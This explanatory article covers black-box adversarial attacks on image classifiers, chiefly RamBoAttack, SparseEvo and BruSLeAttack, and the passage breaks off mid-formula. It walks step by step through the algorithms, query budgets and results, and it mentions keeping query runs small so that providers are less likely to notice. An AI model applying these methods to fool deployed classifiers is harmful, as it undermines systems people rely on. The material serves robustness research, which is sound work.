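# RamBoAttack, SparseEvo and BruSLeAttack: Damith Ranasinghe's work on black-box attacks against image classifiers

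## Black-box attacks on image classifiers, and RamBoAttack

Damith Ranasinghe is a computer scientist at the University of Adelaide in Australia. Between 2022 and 2024, Ranasinghe, Viet Quoc Vo and Ehsan Abbasnejad published three black-box attacks, RamBoAttack, SparseEvo and BruSLeAttack. Each is a method for making an image classifier give a wrong answer when the attacker can only send it images and read its outputs. Vo worked on all three as a doctoral student supervised by Ranasinghe and Abbasnejad, and collected them in a thesis, *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2023).

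An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "traffic light". An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model misclassify it, although a person would still see a traffic light. The source image is the correctly classified picture that the attacker wants misclassified. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as "street lamp", which is considerably harder.

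A white-box attacker can see the whole model, including its weights, and calculate which pixel changes will shift the output. A black-box attacker can see neither the weights nor the design, and can only send the model inputs and observe its replies. Each input and its reply make up a query. In a score-based attack, the reply includes the model's confidence scores. In a decision-based attack, it contains only the predicted label, which gives the attacker very little information because most small changes to an image don't change the label. A targeted decision-based attack therefore begins with a starting image that the model already gives the label the attacker wants. The attacker alters it step by step until it resembles the source image, which is the one the attacker wants misclassified, while keeping the wanted label throughout.

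RamBoAttack is a dense attack, which may change every pixel slightly. The change is usually measured by distortion, the l2 (straight-line) distance between the source image and the altered image, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences across all colour values. SparseEvo and BruSLeAttack are sparse attacks, which change few pixels but can change each one by any amount. The l0 norm counts the changed pixels, and sparsity is the fraction of the image's pixels that were changed, so lower sparsity means fewer changed pixels.

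Attackers work within a query budget, the number of queries allowed. Vo gives practical reasons for keeping it small: queries cost money and take time, commercial services limit how fast a customer may send them, and a provider can notice a rapid run of near-identical images. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong label within a given query budget and a given limit on distortion or sparsity. A success rate is hard to interpret unless both are stated.

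### Earlier attacks and their hard cases

*RamBoAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2021) treats a targeted attack as the optimisation problem of finding the image with the least distortion from the source image that the model still labels with the target class. If every possible image is a point in space, the decision boundary is the surface where the model's label flips. The starting image lies on one side of this boundary and the source image on the other, and the attacker wants the point on the starting image's side that is nearest to the source.

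RamBoAttack was compared with three earlier label-only attacks. Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2018, moves along the boundary by trying random changes that bring the image closer to the source image, and keeps a change only if the target label holds. Sign-OPT, by Minhao Cheng and colleagues (2020), searches over directions leading out from the source image. It uses a single query to test whether a slight turn brings the boundary nearer or moves it further away, and combines many such results to estimate a gradient, the direction of fastest improvement. HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright (2020), estimates a gradient at a point on the boundary from random samples around it, takes a step, and then uses binary search to return to the boundary. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both need far fewer queries than Boundary Attack.

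To find where these attacks fail, Vo and colleagues tested them on all 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They paired each source image with a starting image from each of the nine wrong classes, making 90,000 pairs, and allowed each attack 50,000 queries per pair. They called a pair a hard case if the attack could not bring the distortion below a threshold, which was 0.9 in the main count. This threshold was lenient, because Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump had reached distortions below 0.3 after only 10,000 queries in their developers' reported results.

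All three attacks had many hard cases, and the failures clustered in particular pairs of classes. More queries did not necessarily help. In one attempt to get a car classified as a dog, even 100,000 queries brought no further improvement. The starting image also mattered. For one car photograph, Boundary Attack did better from one picture of a dog, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better from another. An attacker has no established way to predict which starting image will work, and trying several uses up queries.

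The explanation that Vo and colleagues offer is the local minimum: a point that beats everything near it but is not the best overall. Close to such a point the true gradient becomes small, so an estimate built from yes-or-no answers is mostly noise and the search wanders. They illustrated the trap with a toy model whose "images" have just two coordinates, z1 and z2. Its decision boundary is the curve

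z2 = (z1 − 2)(z1 − 1)²(z1 + 1)³

with the target class above the curve and the source class below. Between z1 = −1 and z1 = 2 the curve has two troughs with a hump between them, so a search that follows the boundary can settle in the wrong place.

They ran each attack 100,000 times from the same starting point with different random seeds. Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never reached the best point, and HopSkipJump reached it in 2.5% of runs. RamBoAttack always came at or near it. The comparison slightly favors RamBoAttack, because "at or near" is a looser test than reaching the exact optimum. Vo and colleagues also note that all of the older attacks can find the best point from a different start. The toy model therefore shows how a search gets stuck, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with real images, for which the count of hard cases is better evidence.

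### How RamBoAttack works

According to Vo and colleagues, gradient estimation works well far from the source image, where the gradients are large enough to estimate, and very near a good solution, where only small refinements remain, but less well in between. RamBoAttack therefore uses gradient estimation at the beginning and end, and a different kind of search, BlockDescent, in the middle.

RamBoAttack first runs HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT unmodified. Every few hundred queries on CIFAR-10, or every one to two thousand on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), it checks how much the distortion has fallen. If the drop is below a small threshold, it treats the search as stuck and switches to BlockDescent, which continues from the current image.

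That image still carries the target label. BlockDescent pulls small parts of it towards the source image, and one step goes like this:

1. Pick a random position in one of the three colour channels and take the small square block around it. In the published settings a block reaches one pixel out from its centre in each direction. On CIFAR-10 the attack changes one block at a time, on ImageNet sixteen.
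2. Move every value in the block by a fixed amount δ towards the corresponding value in the source image. In symbols, new block = old block + δ × sign(source block − old block).
3. Measure the distance from the new image to the source. If it has not fallen, throw the change away without asking the model.
4. Otherwise send the new image to the model. Keep the change if the reply is still the target label, and discard it if not.

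Step 3 is needed because a move of fixed size can overshoot. A value less than δ/2 from its goal ends up further away after the move. The attacker holds both images, so they can measure the distance without a query. Together, the two checks ensure that distortion never rises during this stage.

A cycle ends once the blocks have covered all the positions, and δ then shrinks by a factor of 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet. The initial δ is the largest difference between the current image and the source on CIFAR-10, and the median difference on ImageNet. If it is too small, the attack wastes queries on slow progress, and if it is too large, nearly every move overshoots. BlockDescent also stops when progress stalls. RamBoAttack uses a moving average to measure that progress because the gains are so irregular from query to query.

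The last stage returns to gradient estimation, starting from a better position, to refine the result. Both published variants use Sign-OPT for this stage because Vo and colleagues found it better than HopSkipJump at refinement. The variants differ in their first stage, where one uses HopSkipJump and the other uses Sign-OPT.

BlockDescent's changes to small blocks can get out of a trap that holds a gradient method, partly because BlockDescent estimates no gradient and so avoids the misleading estimates that a flat stretch of boundary can produce. Vo and colleagues add a reason specific to images. The classifiers they attacked are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to detect local patterns, and a change to a small square acts directly on what those filters detect. They compared the altered pixels with the output of Grad-CAM, a tool that highlights the regions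 most responsible for a classification. In hard cases, RamBoAttack's changes were concentrated on the regions that made the starting image recognisable, whereas the older attacks spread theirs over the whole picture. The evidence is a set of example images, with no measure of overlap across the test set, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

The problem has many local minima and no usable derivative, so Vo and colleagues say they cannot guarantee finding the best adversarial example.

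### What it gained

To measure ordinary performance, Vo and colleagues built balanced sets that spread the attempts evenly over classes. The ImageNet set paired one image from each of 200 source classes with five target classes, for 1,000 pairs. They used it to attack ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The CIFAR-10 set had 900 pairs and was used to attack a smaller network.

| Attack | ImageNet success, 25,000 queries | ImageNet success, 50,000 queries | ImageNet median distortion, 50,000 queries | CIFAR-10 success, 50,000 queries |
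|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 5.5% | 16.6% | 20.71 | 45.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.4% | 82.0% | 4.87 | 55.3% |
| Sign-OPT | 46.3% | 73.3% | 5.87 | 59.1% |
| RamBoAttack, HopSkipJump start | 53.1% | 93.1% | 3.92 | 59.9% |
| RamBoAttack, Sign-OPT start | 57.5% | 92.3% | 3.84 | 60.1% |

With a budget of 50,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump failed on 180 of the 1,000 pairs, while the RamBoAttack variant that begins with HopSkipJump failed on 69. At 25,000 queries, the same variant was less than two points ahead, so much of its advantage depends on the larger budget.

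Vo and colleagues give the distortion limit used to calculate success rates on CIFAR-10, which is 0.3, but not the one for ImageNet, and Vo's thesis repeats the ImageNet table without it. The limit cannot be worked out from the other figures, because they are inconsistent with a single limit for every attack. At 25,000 queries, Sign-OPT had a median distortion of 9.81 and succeeded on fewer than half of the pairs, which implies a limit below 9.81. HopSkipJump had a median of 10.87 and succeeded on more than half, which implies a limit of at least 10.87. The median distortions do not depend on any limit, and at 50,000 queries they also favour RamBoAttack, so the ranking looks sound even if the exact percentages are hard to interpret.

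On CIFAR-10 the improvement in success rate is much smaller, with RamBoAttack at about 60%, Sign-OPT at 59% and HopSkipJump at 55%. The median distortion also changes little, from 0.273 with HopSkipJump to 0.260 with the RamBoAttack variant built on it. But the mean falls from 0.460 to 0.300, and the standard deviation from 0.683 to 0.178. This suggests that RamBoAttack mainly removes a small number of results with very high distortion.

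The full run over the 90,000 CIFAR-10 pairs fits this reading. With 50,000 queries and a distortion limit between 0.9 and 1.1, RamBoAttack left roughly a tenth as many hard cases as Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump. It left about a fifth as many at a limit of 0.8 and half as many at 0.7. RamBoAttack succeeds in cases where the other attacks would fail badly, and its advantage shrinks as the limit gets stricter.

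Vo and colleagues also tested on sets made up entirely of hard cases. One set held 400 CIFAR-10 pairs on which Boundary Attack had failed, and another held 400 on which Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump had failed. RamBoAttack did better on both. But choosing pairs on which older attacks failed favors any new attack, which may fail just as often on other pairs. Vo and colleagues therefore applied the same criterion to RamBoAttack's own results, found 115 pairs on which it had failed, and ran all the attacks on those. RamBoAttack still reached lower mean and median distortion and higher success rates, with the widest margins at 25,000 queries and distortion limits above 1.0. So the older methods do not handle RamBoAttack's hard cases easily either. This reversed test covers only CIFAR-10. The hard set for ImageNet, 120 pairs, again came from the failures of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, so the balanced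 set is the fairer guide for that dataset.

Another experiment tested how much the attacks depend on the starting image. The researchers took 100 pairs from each of the two CIFAR-10 hard sets and replaced the starting image with ten others chosen at random. RamBoAttack's results mostly varied less between starting images than those of the older attacks, and had lower average distortion. This consistency may matter more than the average success rate to an attacker who has only one or two pictures of the target class.

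The benefit is largely confined to targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts, RamBoAttack reached about 97% success on CIFAR-10 at a distortion limit of 0.5 with 25,000 queries, similar to Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. On ImageNet it beat HopSkipJump but only matched Sign-OPT. Presumably an untargeted search is less likely to get stuck because it can end in any wrong class, of which ImageNet has 999.

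### Label-only attacks of 2025 and 2026

Newer dense attacks work with far fewer queries than the 25,000 to 50,000 allowed in the RamBoAttack experiments. But most solve a somewhat different problem, so a direct ranking is impossible.

In *ADBA* (AAAI 2025), Wang, Zuo and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on six ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10,000 queries. The better variant of their attack succeeded on at least 99.5% of images for every classifier and needed between 198 and 686 queries on average. Under the same conditions, HopSkipJump succeeded on 13% to 30% of images and Sign-OPT on 18% to 43%.

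Wang and colleagues save queries by testing only which of two directions is better. Earlier searches measure how far along each direction the label flips, and RayS, a 2020 attack on which ADBA builds, uses about ten queries for each measurement. Wang and colleagues test both directions at the same distance, and if only one flips the label, that one is better. Otherwise they try again. If the distance is the median of the expected flipping points, each direction has an even chance of flipping the label, so each attempt separates the two with probability one half. A comparison should therefore take two attempts on average, or four queries. In practice it took between 3.4 and 3.9.

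ADBA limits the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single colour value, to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it changes every value by the same amount. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 0.05 gives an l2 distance of about 19, several times the median distortion that RamBoAttack reached with 50,000 queries. A successful ADBA attack could therefore count as a poor result by RamBoAttack's measure. ADBA also accepts any wrong label rather than requiring a chosen one, as does *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), which also builds on RayS.

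*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents ARS-OPT, an attack closer in kind to RamBoAttack. It minimises l2 distortion and covers both targeted and untargeted attacks. ARS-OPT adds momentum to the gradient estimates of the Sign-OPT family, estimating the gradient at a point further along the search's recent direction instead of at its current position. Xu and colleagues report better query efficiency than 13 other attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Their review of related work discusses seventeen label-only attacks, but not RamBoAttack. The two methods could be combined, because RamBoAttack's gradient method is replaceable and a faster one could take over its opening stage.

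*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches among short numerical codes instead of images. An encoder compresses the source image into a code, and a decoder turns each candidate code back into an image for the model to classify.

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) also address the problem of where to start, for targeted attacks under the l-infinity norm, in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount. They take a picture of the target class and note whether each colour value is above or below the corresponding value in the source image. This gives a direction to search in, but it discards the size of the differences, so the direction may never reach the target class. In a test with 5,000 ImageNet images, directions from target-class pictures reached the target 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions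 from unrelated pictures.

GuidedRay therefore generates many varied candidates from one or more images of the target class and tests each with one query before refining any of them. Yuan and colleagues report that it had a higher success rate than five other attacks on three datasets, at every budget they tested from 500 to 5,000 queries. Vo and colleagues had judged that trying many starting images would take too many queries and be too easy to detect, and had built an attack that could recover from a poor start. GuidedRay uses only one query to test each candidate, so much of their objection about the number of queries no longer applies.

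## SparseEvo: changing few pixels when only the label is visible

RamBoAttack is a dense attack. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduces SparseEvo, a sparse attack that also uses only the predicted label.

### Why the fewest pixels are hard to find

A photograph at the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels. In one of Vo and colleagues' examples, the attack changed 78 of them. There are more than 10²⁵¹ ways to choose 78 pixels from that many, and the attacker must also pick a colour for each. Finding the smallest set that changes the label is NP-hard, a result that *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) traces to 1997 work by Davis and colleagues. Every known method for solving NP-hard problems exactly can become impractically slow as the problem grows, so practical attacks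 look for a small set that may not be the smallest.

The l2 distance falls a little whenever a pixel's colour moves a little towards its source value, but the count of changed pixels falls only when the colour returns all the way. An attacker who could see confidence scores would notice the score for the wanted label dropping as pixels returned to their source colours. The label itself stays the same until one restoration too many flips it, so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether an image is one pixel away from failure or thousands.

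Vo and colleagues tested whether they could adapt a dense attack to change few pixels. They ran HopSkipJump on 100 targeted CIFAR-10 pairs and, after each step, restored as many pixels as they could without changing the label. After 20,000 queries, the images still differed from the source in 94% of their pixels on average, compared with 2.5% for SparseEvo after 2,000 queries. Each HopSkipJump step changes the whole image again. The adaptation may have been weaker than necessary, because it is described as keeping the pixels that differed least from the source, whereas the usual practice is to keep those that differ most.

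### Searching over a mask

SparseEvo does away with the choice of colour. A changed pixel always takes the colour that the starting image has at the same position. That leaves one yes-or-no decision per pixel, which the attacker records in a mask v, a grid of zeros and ones:

altered image = (1 − v) × source image + v × starting image

A zero in the mask keeps the source pixel, and a one copies the pixel from the starting image. For a 224 by 224 image, the mask has 50,176 entries. Each pixel has two options instead of the 16.7 million colours of an ordinary digital image. A mask of all ones reproduces the starting image, which already has the label the attacker wants, so the attacker only has to reduce the number of ones while keeping that label. But the most effective colour for a pixel may not be the one in the starting image. Even the successful mask with the fewest ones can therefore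 change many more pixels than would be necessary if any colour were allowed.

An untargeted attack needs no picture of another class, because the attacker adds noise to the source image until the model misclassifies it. Vo and colleagues had the most success with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

SparseEvo searches for a good mask with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of ten masks, combines and varies them, and replaces bad ones with better ones. Each mask starts with a 1 wherever the source and starting images differ. The attacker then switches some 1s to 0 at random, about 200 on ImageNet. If the model no longer returns the wanted label, the attacker picks again at random which 1s to switch.

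The fitness of a mask, for which lower is better, is the l2 distance between the source image and the altered image if the wanted label holds, and infinity if it doesn't. Vo and colleagues found that this worked better than the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Each round then costs one query:

1. Pick two masks at random, leaving out the best one, and build a mix by taking each entry from one or the other with equal probability.
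2. Multiply the best mask by the mix, entry by entry. The result has a one only where both have a one.
3. Mutate the result by switching a small share of its ones to zero. The share is 0.1% in targeted attacks on ImageNet and 0.4% in untargeted ones.
4. Build the altered image, query the model and calculate the fitness. If it beats the fitness of the worst mask in the population, the new mask takes that place.

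Here is an example of one early round on an eight-pixel image, with a population of three. The source and starting images differ by 2 units at pixels 2 and 5 and by 1 unit at every other pixel.

| Mask | Pixels 1 to 8 | Distance from source |
|---|---|---|
| Best mask | 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 2.45 |
| Second mask | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 | 3.00 |
| Worst mask | 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 3.46 |
| Random mix of second and worst | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 2.83 |
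| Best mask × mix | 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 2.00 |
| Child, after mutation switches off pixel 6 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 1.73 |

The attacker sends only the child to the model, as an image with the starting image's colours at pixels 1, 4 and 7 and the source image's colours elsewhere. If the model gives this image the wanted label, the child replaces the worst mask and becomes the new best. Otherwise the child's fitness is infinite, and the population doesn't change.

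### A search that only removes pixels

The mix in the example has a one at pixel 2, but the best mask has a zero there, so their product is zero. The same holds at every position, so recombination can never add a pixel that the best mask lacks. Mutation only switches ones to zeros, so every child is the best mask with some pixels removed.

Any child that keeps the wanted label is therefore closer to the source than the best mask was, so it becomes the new best and replaces the worst. After nine such successes, the nine other original masks are gone, and every mask in the population contains all the pixels of the current best. Mixing two of them then gives a one wherever the best mask has a one, so the multiplication changes nothing. Under the published rules, SparseEvo is then a random search that removes a small batch of pixels from its best mask and keeps the removal if the image still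 gets the wanted label. The tuning tests on CIFAR-10 fit this account, since populations of 10 to 50 gave similar results and the mutation rate mattered more.

SparseEvo makes steady progress because no accepted step ever adds a pixel. When Vo and colleagues let mutation switch some zeros back to ones, the search became slightly slower. The drawback is that SparseEvo can't restore a pixel it removed early, even if keeping that pixel would have made many others unnecessary, so it may get stuck with a larger mask than it needed. Unlike RamBoAttack, SparseEvo doesn't change its search method when progress stalls.

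### Results on ImageNet

Vo and colleagues took 200 correctly classified ImageNet images from 200 classes and gave each five target labels, for 1,000 targeted attempts. They attacked ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, a newer kind of network that cuts a picture into square patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. Their black-box comparison was Pointwise, a label-only attack that Lukas Schott and colleagues published in 2019. They also ran PGD0, a white-box attack, as a benchmark with no query limit. The results for ResNet-50 were:

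| Attack | Queries | Untargeted: median sparsity | Untargeted: success | Queries | Targeted: median sparsity | Targeted: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 2,000 | 0.16% | 68.0% | 10,000 | 99.97% | 0% |
| SparseEvo | 2,000 | 0.08% | 96.5% | 10,000 | 5.11% | 48.5% |
| Pointwise | 5,000 | 0.12% | 77.0% | 20,000 | 99.75% | 0% |
| SparseEvo | 5,000 | 0.08% | 99.0% | 20,000 | 0.76% | 99.1% |
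| PGD0 (white-box) | no limit | 0.05% | 100% | no limit | 0.61% | 99.0% |

Vo and colleagues do not state the sparsity limits behind these success rates, but the targeted test's median of 5.11% and success rate of 48.5% imply a limit of about 5%. SparseEvo did better with 1,000 queries than Pointwise did with 5,000 in untargeted attacks, and better with 10,000 than Pointwise did with 20,000 in targeted attacks. In one targeted example, changing 78 pixels, or 0.16% of the image, made the classifier label a traffic light as a street sign. This was much better than the typical result for ResNet-50, a median of about 380 pixels even after 20,000 queries.

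Pointwise fails at targeted attacks mostly because it runs out of queries before the quality of its search can matter. With each query, it returns one colour channel of one random pixel to its source value and keeps the change if the label stays the same. The image has 150,528 such values, so 20,000 queries can restore at most 13% of them. A pixel counts as changed until all three of its channels are restored. If the restored values fall at random, only about 0.13³ of the pixels, or 0.2%, are fully restored. That leaves a sparsity of 99.8%, close to the measured median of 99.75%.

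A fairer baseline is a version of Pointwise that Vo and colleagues modified to restore several values per query. On 100 targeted ImageNet pairs, its best setting reduced mean sparsity to 35% after 20,000 queries, while SparseEvo reduced it to 1%.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, reran SparseEvo and Pointwise and confirmed the large gap in targeted attacks, but their results for untargeted attacks were mixed. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and 5,000 queries, SparseEvo had the higher success rate at a sparsity limit of 1% (87.5% against 80.0%), but Pointwise had the lower median sparsity (0.16% against 0.23%). On CIFAR-10 with 500 queries, Pointwise did better on both success rate (96% against 86%) and median sparsity (0.59% against 2.15%). Zhou and colleagues count changed colour values instead of changed pixels, which can make Pointwise's sparsity look up to three times lower. That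 could account for its lower median on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

Zhou and colleagues' attack, RLGPA, also begins with a full set of changes and removes them in groups. Unlike SparseEvo, it can use a record of failed removals to decide what to try next. With 20,000 queries and a limit of 0.5%, it succeeded in 75.5% of targeted attempts on ResNet-50, compared with 29.0% for SparseEvo. A small neural network chooses among several rules for grouping and ordering the removals, but on CIFAR-10 a fixed rule based on the record alone did about as well. This suggests that SparseEvo wastes many queries on removals similar to ones that have already failed.

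### A convolutional network against a transformer

Vo and colleagues compared the two architectures by attacking both with SparseEvo on 100 ImageNet images. The figures are the shares of attempts each model withstood.

| Attack | Sparsity limit | Queries | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.4% | 2,000 | 5% | 25% |
| Untargeted | 0.4% | 5,000 | 0% | 7% |
| Targeted | 2% | 10,000 | 66.8% | 20% |
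| Targeted | 2% | 20,000 | 2.2% | 2.4% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that the transformer appears less susceptible overall. The untargeted results support this, but in the targeted attacks the transformer was far more susceptible than ResNet-50 at 10,000 queries and about equally susceptible at 20,000.

Later tests by Zhou and colleagues gave the opposite result in both settings. With 5,000 queries and a limit of 0.5%, their untargeted SparseEvo attacks succeeded on 93.0% of images against the transformer and 72.0% against ResNet-50. Their targeted attacks, with 20,000 queries, succeeded on 15.5% against the transformer and 29.0% against ResNet-50. The difference between the architectures almost disappeared when they ran σ-zero, a white-box attack much stronger than PGD0. At a limit of 0.1%, its untargeted attacks succeeded on every image against both models, and its targeted attacks succeeded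 on 60.5% against ResNet-50 and 57.5% against the transformer. Neither architecture seems reliably harder to fool with a few pixels, and the ranking under SparseEvo depends on the query budget, the limit and the test set.

### How strong is the white-box benchmark?

Vo and colleagues present SparseEvo as comparable to PGD0, which they call the state of the art among white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the targeted success rates were almost the same, at 99.1% and 99.0%. The significance of this result depends on how close PGD0 comes to the best possible attack with full access to the model.

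Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, built PGD0 from projected gradient descent, a standard dense attack. PGD0 uses the gradient to change the whole image in the direction that most increases the model's error. It then keeps roughly the k pixels with the largest changes, restores the rest and repeats. Restoring those pixels can undo much of the gradient step's progress. In an appendix, Vo and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting image may be a poor starting point for the next step, and that PGD0 is therefore not always an upper bound.

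In SparseEvo's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it changed a median of 2.5% of the pixels with 2,000 queries, while the white-box attack PGD0 changed 7.0%, nearly three times as many. An attacker who can see the whole model can also run any black-box attack on it, so the best white-box attack must do at least as well as SparseEvo. PGD0 therefore fell well short of the best possible white-box attack in this test.

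Earlier results also pointed to this weakness. Croce and Hein tested attacks that could change 100 pixels on a simplified version of ImageNet. PGD0 succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool, an older white-box attack, and 64.0% for their own score-based black-box attack. They recommended PGD0 mainly for its speed. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found that with 50 pixels PGD0 left a ResNet-50 wrong on 81.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 95.8% for a black-box attack that used confidence scores. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) explain that PGD0 tends to get trapped in local maxima of the model's error because cutting the change down to a few pixels often sends the search in a different direction from the gradient.

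σ-zero avoids much of this trouble by making the count itself smooth. Cinà and colleagues replace the number of changed values with the sum of δ² / (δ² + σ), where δ is the change to one colour value and σ is a small constant. Each term is zero for an unchanged value and close to one for a clearly changed value, so the attack can follow a gradient towards fewer changes. It also sets the smallest changes to zero, with a threshold that rises while the image fools the model and falls when it doesn't.

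Zhou and colleagues extended σ-zero to targeted attacks and compared it with PGD0 and SparseEvo on ResNet-50. The median sparsity was 0.09% for σ-zero, 0.37% for PGD0 and 0.70% for SparseEvo after 20,000 queries. These figures count colour values, which favours σ-zero because it can change a single channel of a pixel. Even if its true pixel count were three times higher, it would change fewer than half as many pixels as SparseEvo. At a limit of 0.5%, σ-zero succeeded in all attempts, PGD0 in 73.5% and SparseEvo in 29.0%. SparseEvo therefore matches PGD0 at a lenient limit of around 5% but not at a strict one, and an attacker who can see the model still has a large advantage over one who sees only its labels.

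## BruSLeAttack: changing few pixels when confidence scores are visible

An attacker who sees confidence scores can tell whether a change to an image helped even when the label stays the same. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a picture of a traffic light "street sign", and changing a few pixels raises the confidence for that label from 0.1% to 0.2%. The attacker can see the increase and keeps the change, whereas an attacker who sees only the label would get "traffic light" both times.

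Score-based attacks convert the scores into a loss, a number that the attacker tries to lower. In targeted attacks, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the target label, which in this example falls from 6.9 to 6.2. In untargeted attacks, it is usually the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so a loss below zero means the model is wrong.

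In *BruSLeAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024) present a sparse attack, named after Bruce Lee, that uses the classifier's confidence scores. They set out to beat Sparse-RS, the random-search attack by Croce and colleagues.

### Sparse-RS: random swaps

In Sparse-RS, the attacker sets the number of pixels to change, k, and picks k pixels at random. Each gets one of eight extreme colours (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta), whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 1. In every round, the attacker restores some of these pixels, gives random extreme colours to the same number of others, and queries the model. If the loss falls, the attacker keeps the new set; otherwise, the attacker returns to the old one. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the share of changed pixels swapped in each round starts at 5% and drops in steps to 0.5%.

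Blind swapping can work because the attacker doesn't need the very best pixels, only enough good ones. Croce and colleagues proved this for a simplified case, a linear classifier with d on-or-off inputs, where the attacker swaps one input per round. The expected number of queries needed to find k inputs that are all among the m most useful is less than

(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

With 50,176 inputs, finding 50 of the best 5,000 takes fewer than 3,000 queries on average. Testing every input separately would take about 50,000.

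Real networks aren't linear, and targeted attacks on them can take much longer. With 150 changed pixels and up to 100,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded in 95.6% of targeted attempts against ResNet-50. The median attempt took 6,960 queries, but a minority took so many that the mean was 14,470. Sparse-RS keeps no record of which pixels mattered in earlier rounds, and Vo and colleagues saw an opportunity in that.

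### A fixed number of pixels from a random image

BruSLeAttack searches over a mask, as SparseEvo does, but takes the replacement pixels from a random image instead of a picture of the target class. The attacker generates this image once, giving every pixel one of the eight extreme colours. The mask always has B ones, where B is the permitted number of changed pixels. BruSLeAttack rearranges these ones until the classifier outputs the wanted label, whereas SparseEvo reduces the number of changed pixels.

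The attacker therefore needs no picture of the target class, but has to choose B in advance. If an attempt with 200 pixels fails, the attacker must start another with more pixels. A single SparseEvo run, by contrast, produces smaller and smaller successful masks.

Vo and colleagues describe the search space as eight times smaller than that of Sparse-RS. This is correct for a single pixel change, since each position now has one possible colour instead of eight. But the number of complete solutions shrinks by a factor of eight for every changed pixel, or 8⁵⁰⁰ when the attack changes 500 pixels.

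The attacker begins by testing ten random masks and keeping the one with the lowest loss. Each round then costs one query:

1. Decide how many of the B pixels to swap.
2. Choose which pixels to keep by drawing from the current mask, with chances proportional to each pixel's weight.
3. Fill the free places with pixels from outside the mask. Here the chances depend on the weight multiplied by the colour difference between the source image and the random image at that position.
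4. Build the altered image and query the model. Stop if it returns the wanted label.
5. Keep the new mask if the loss has fallen. Otherwise go back to the old one.
6. Update the weights.

The colour differences in step 3 form what Vo and colleagues call the dissimilarity map. For each pixel, it holds the average absolute difference across the three colour channels. Replacing a black pixel with a white one scores 1, and replacing black with black scores 0, so the attack never selects a pixel that would stay the same. Vo and colleagues reason that larger colour changes are likely to move the image towards the decision boundary faster.

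### How the attack learns which pixels matter

If the loss fails to fall after the attacker takes a pixel out, the pixel was probably useful. BruSLeAttack records this in the weight

α = 1 + (a + z)/(n + z) − 1

where n counts the rounds in which the pixel was in the old mask, the new one or both, and a counts the rounds in which the attacker took it out and the loss did not fall. The constant z is 0.01 and prevents division by zero. The two ones cancel, so the weight is close to a/n.

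For example, suppose two pixels have each been in the mask for ten rounds. If removing the first failed to lower the loss four times, its weight is 4.01/10.01, or about 0.40. If removing the second failed to lower the loss once, its weight is 1.01/10.01, or about 0.10. Each time the attacker draws a pixel to keep, the first is about four times as likely to be drawn as the second.

A pixel that has never left the mask has a = 0 and a weight near zero, so it is among the first the attacker tries to remove. If the removal fails, the pixel's weight jumps. While the pixel then stays in the mask, n keeps rising and a doesn't, so its weight gradually falls until the attacker tests it again.

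The formula also gives a weight of 0.01/0.01 = 1 to any pixel outside the mask that the attacker has never tried. After one unsuccessful trial, the weight falls to 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01, so the attacker is about a hundred times less likely to pick that pixel than an untried one with the same colour difference. BruSLeAttack thus mostly explores new positions, while Sparse-RS can return to the same poor ones.

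The record is noisy because the attacker swaps pixels in batches. If 25 pixels leave the mask and the loss doesn't fall, all 25 get credit, although a single important pixel or a poor choice of replacements could have caused the failure. Vo and colleagues derive the weights from a Bayesian model with a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Normally, counts add up in such a model and the estimate becomes more certain with more evidence, but here α stays between 0 and 1 no matter how many rounds pass, so in practice it works more like a running score.

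Two of the published formulas do not match the method as described. One is the equation for a, which credits pixels that entered the mask in a failed round and would therefore reward bad choices. The account above follows the accompanying text and pseudocode, which credit the pixels that left the mask.

The other problem is the share of pixels swapped in round t, which appears as

λ = λ₀ × (t^0.24 + 0.997^t)

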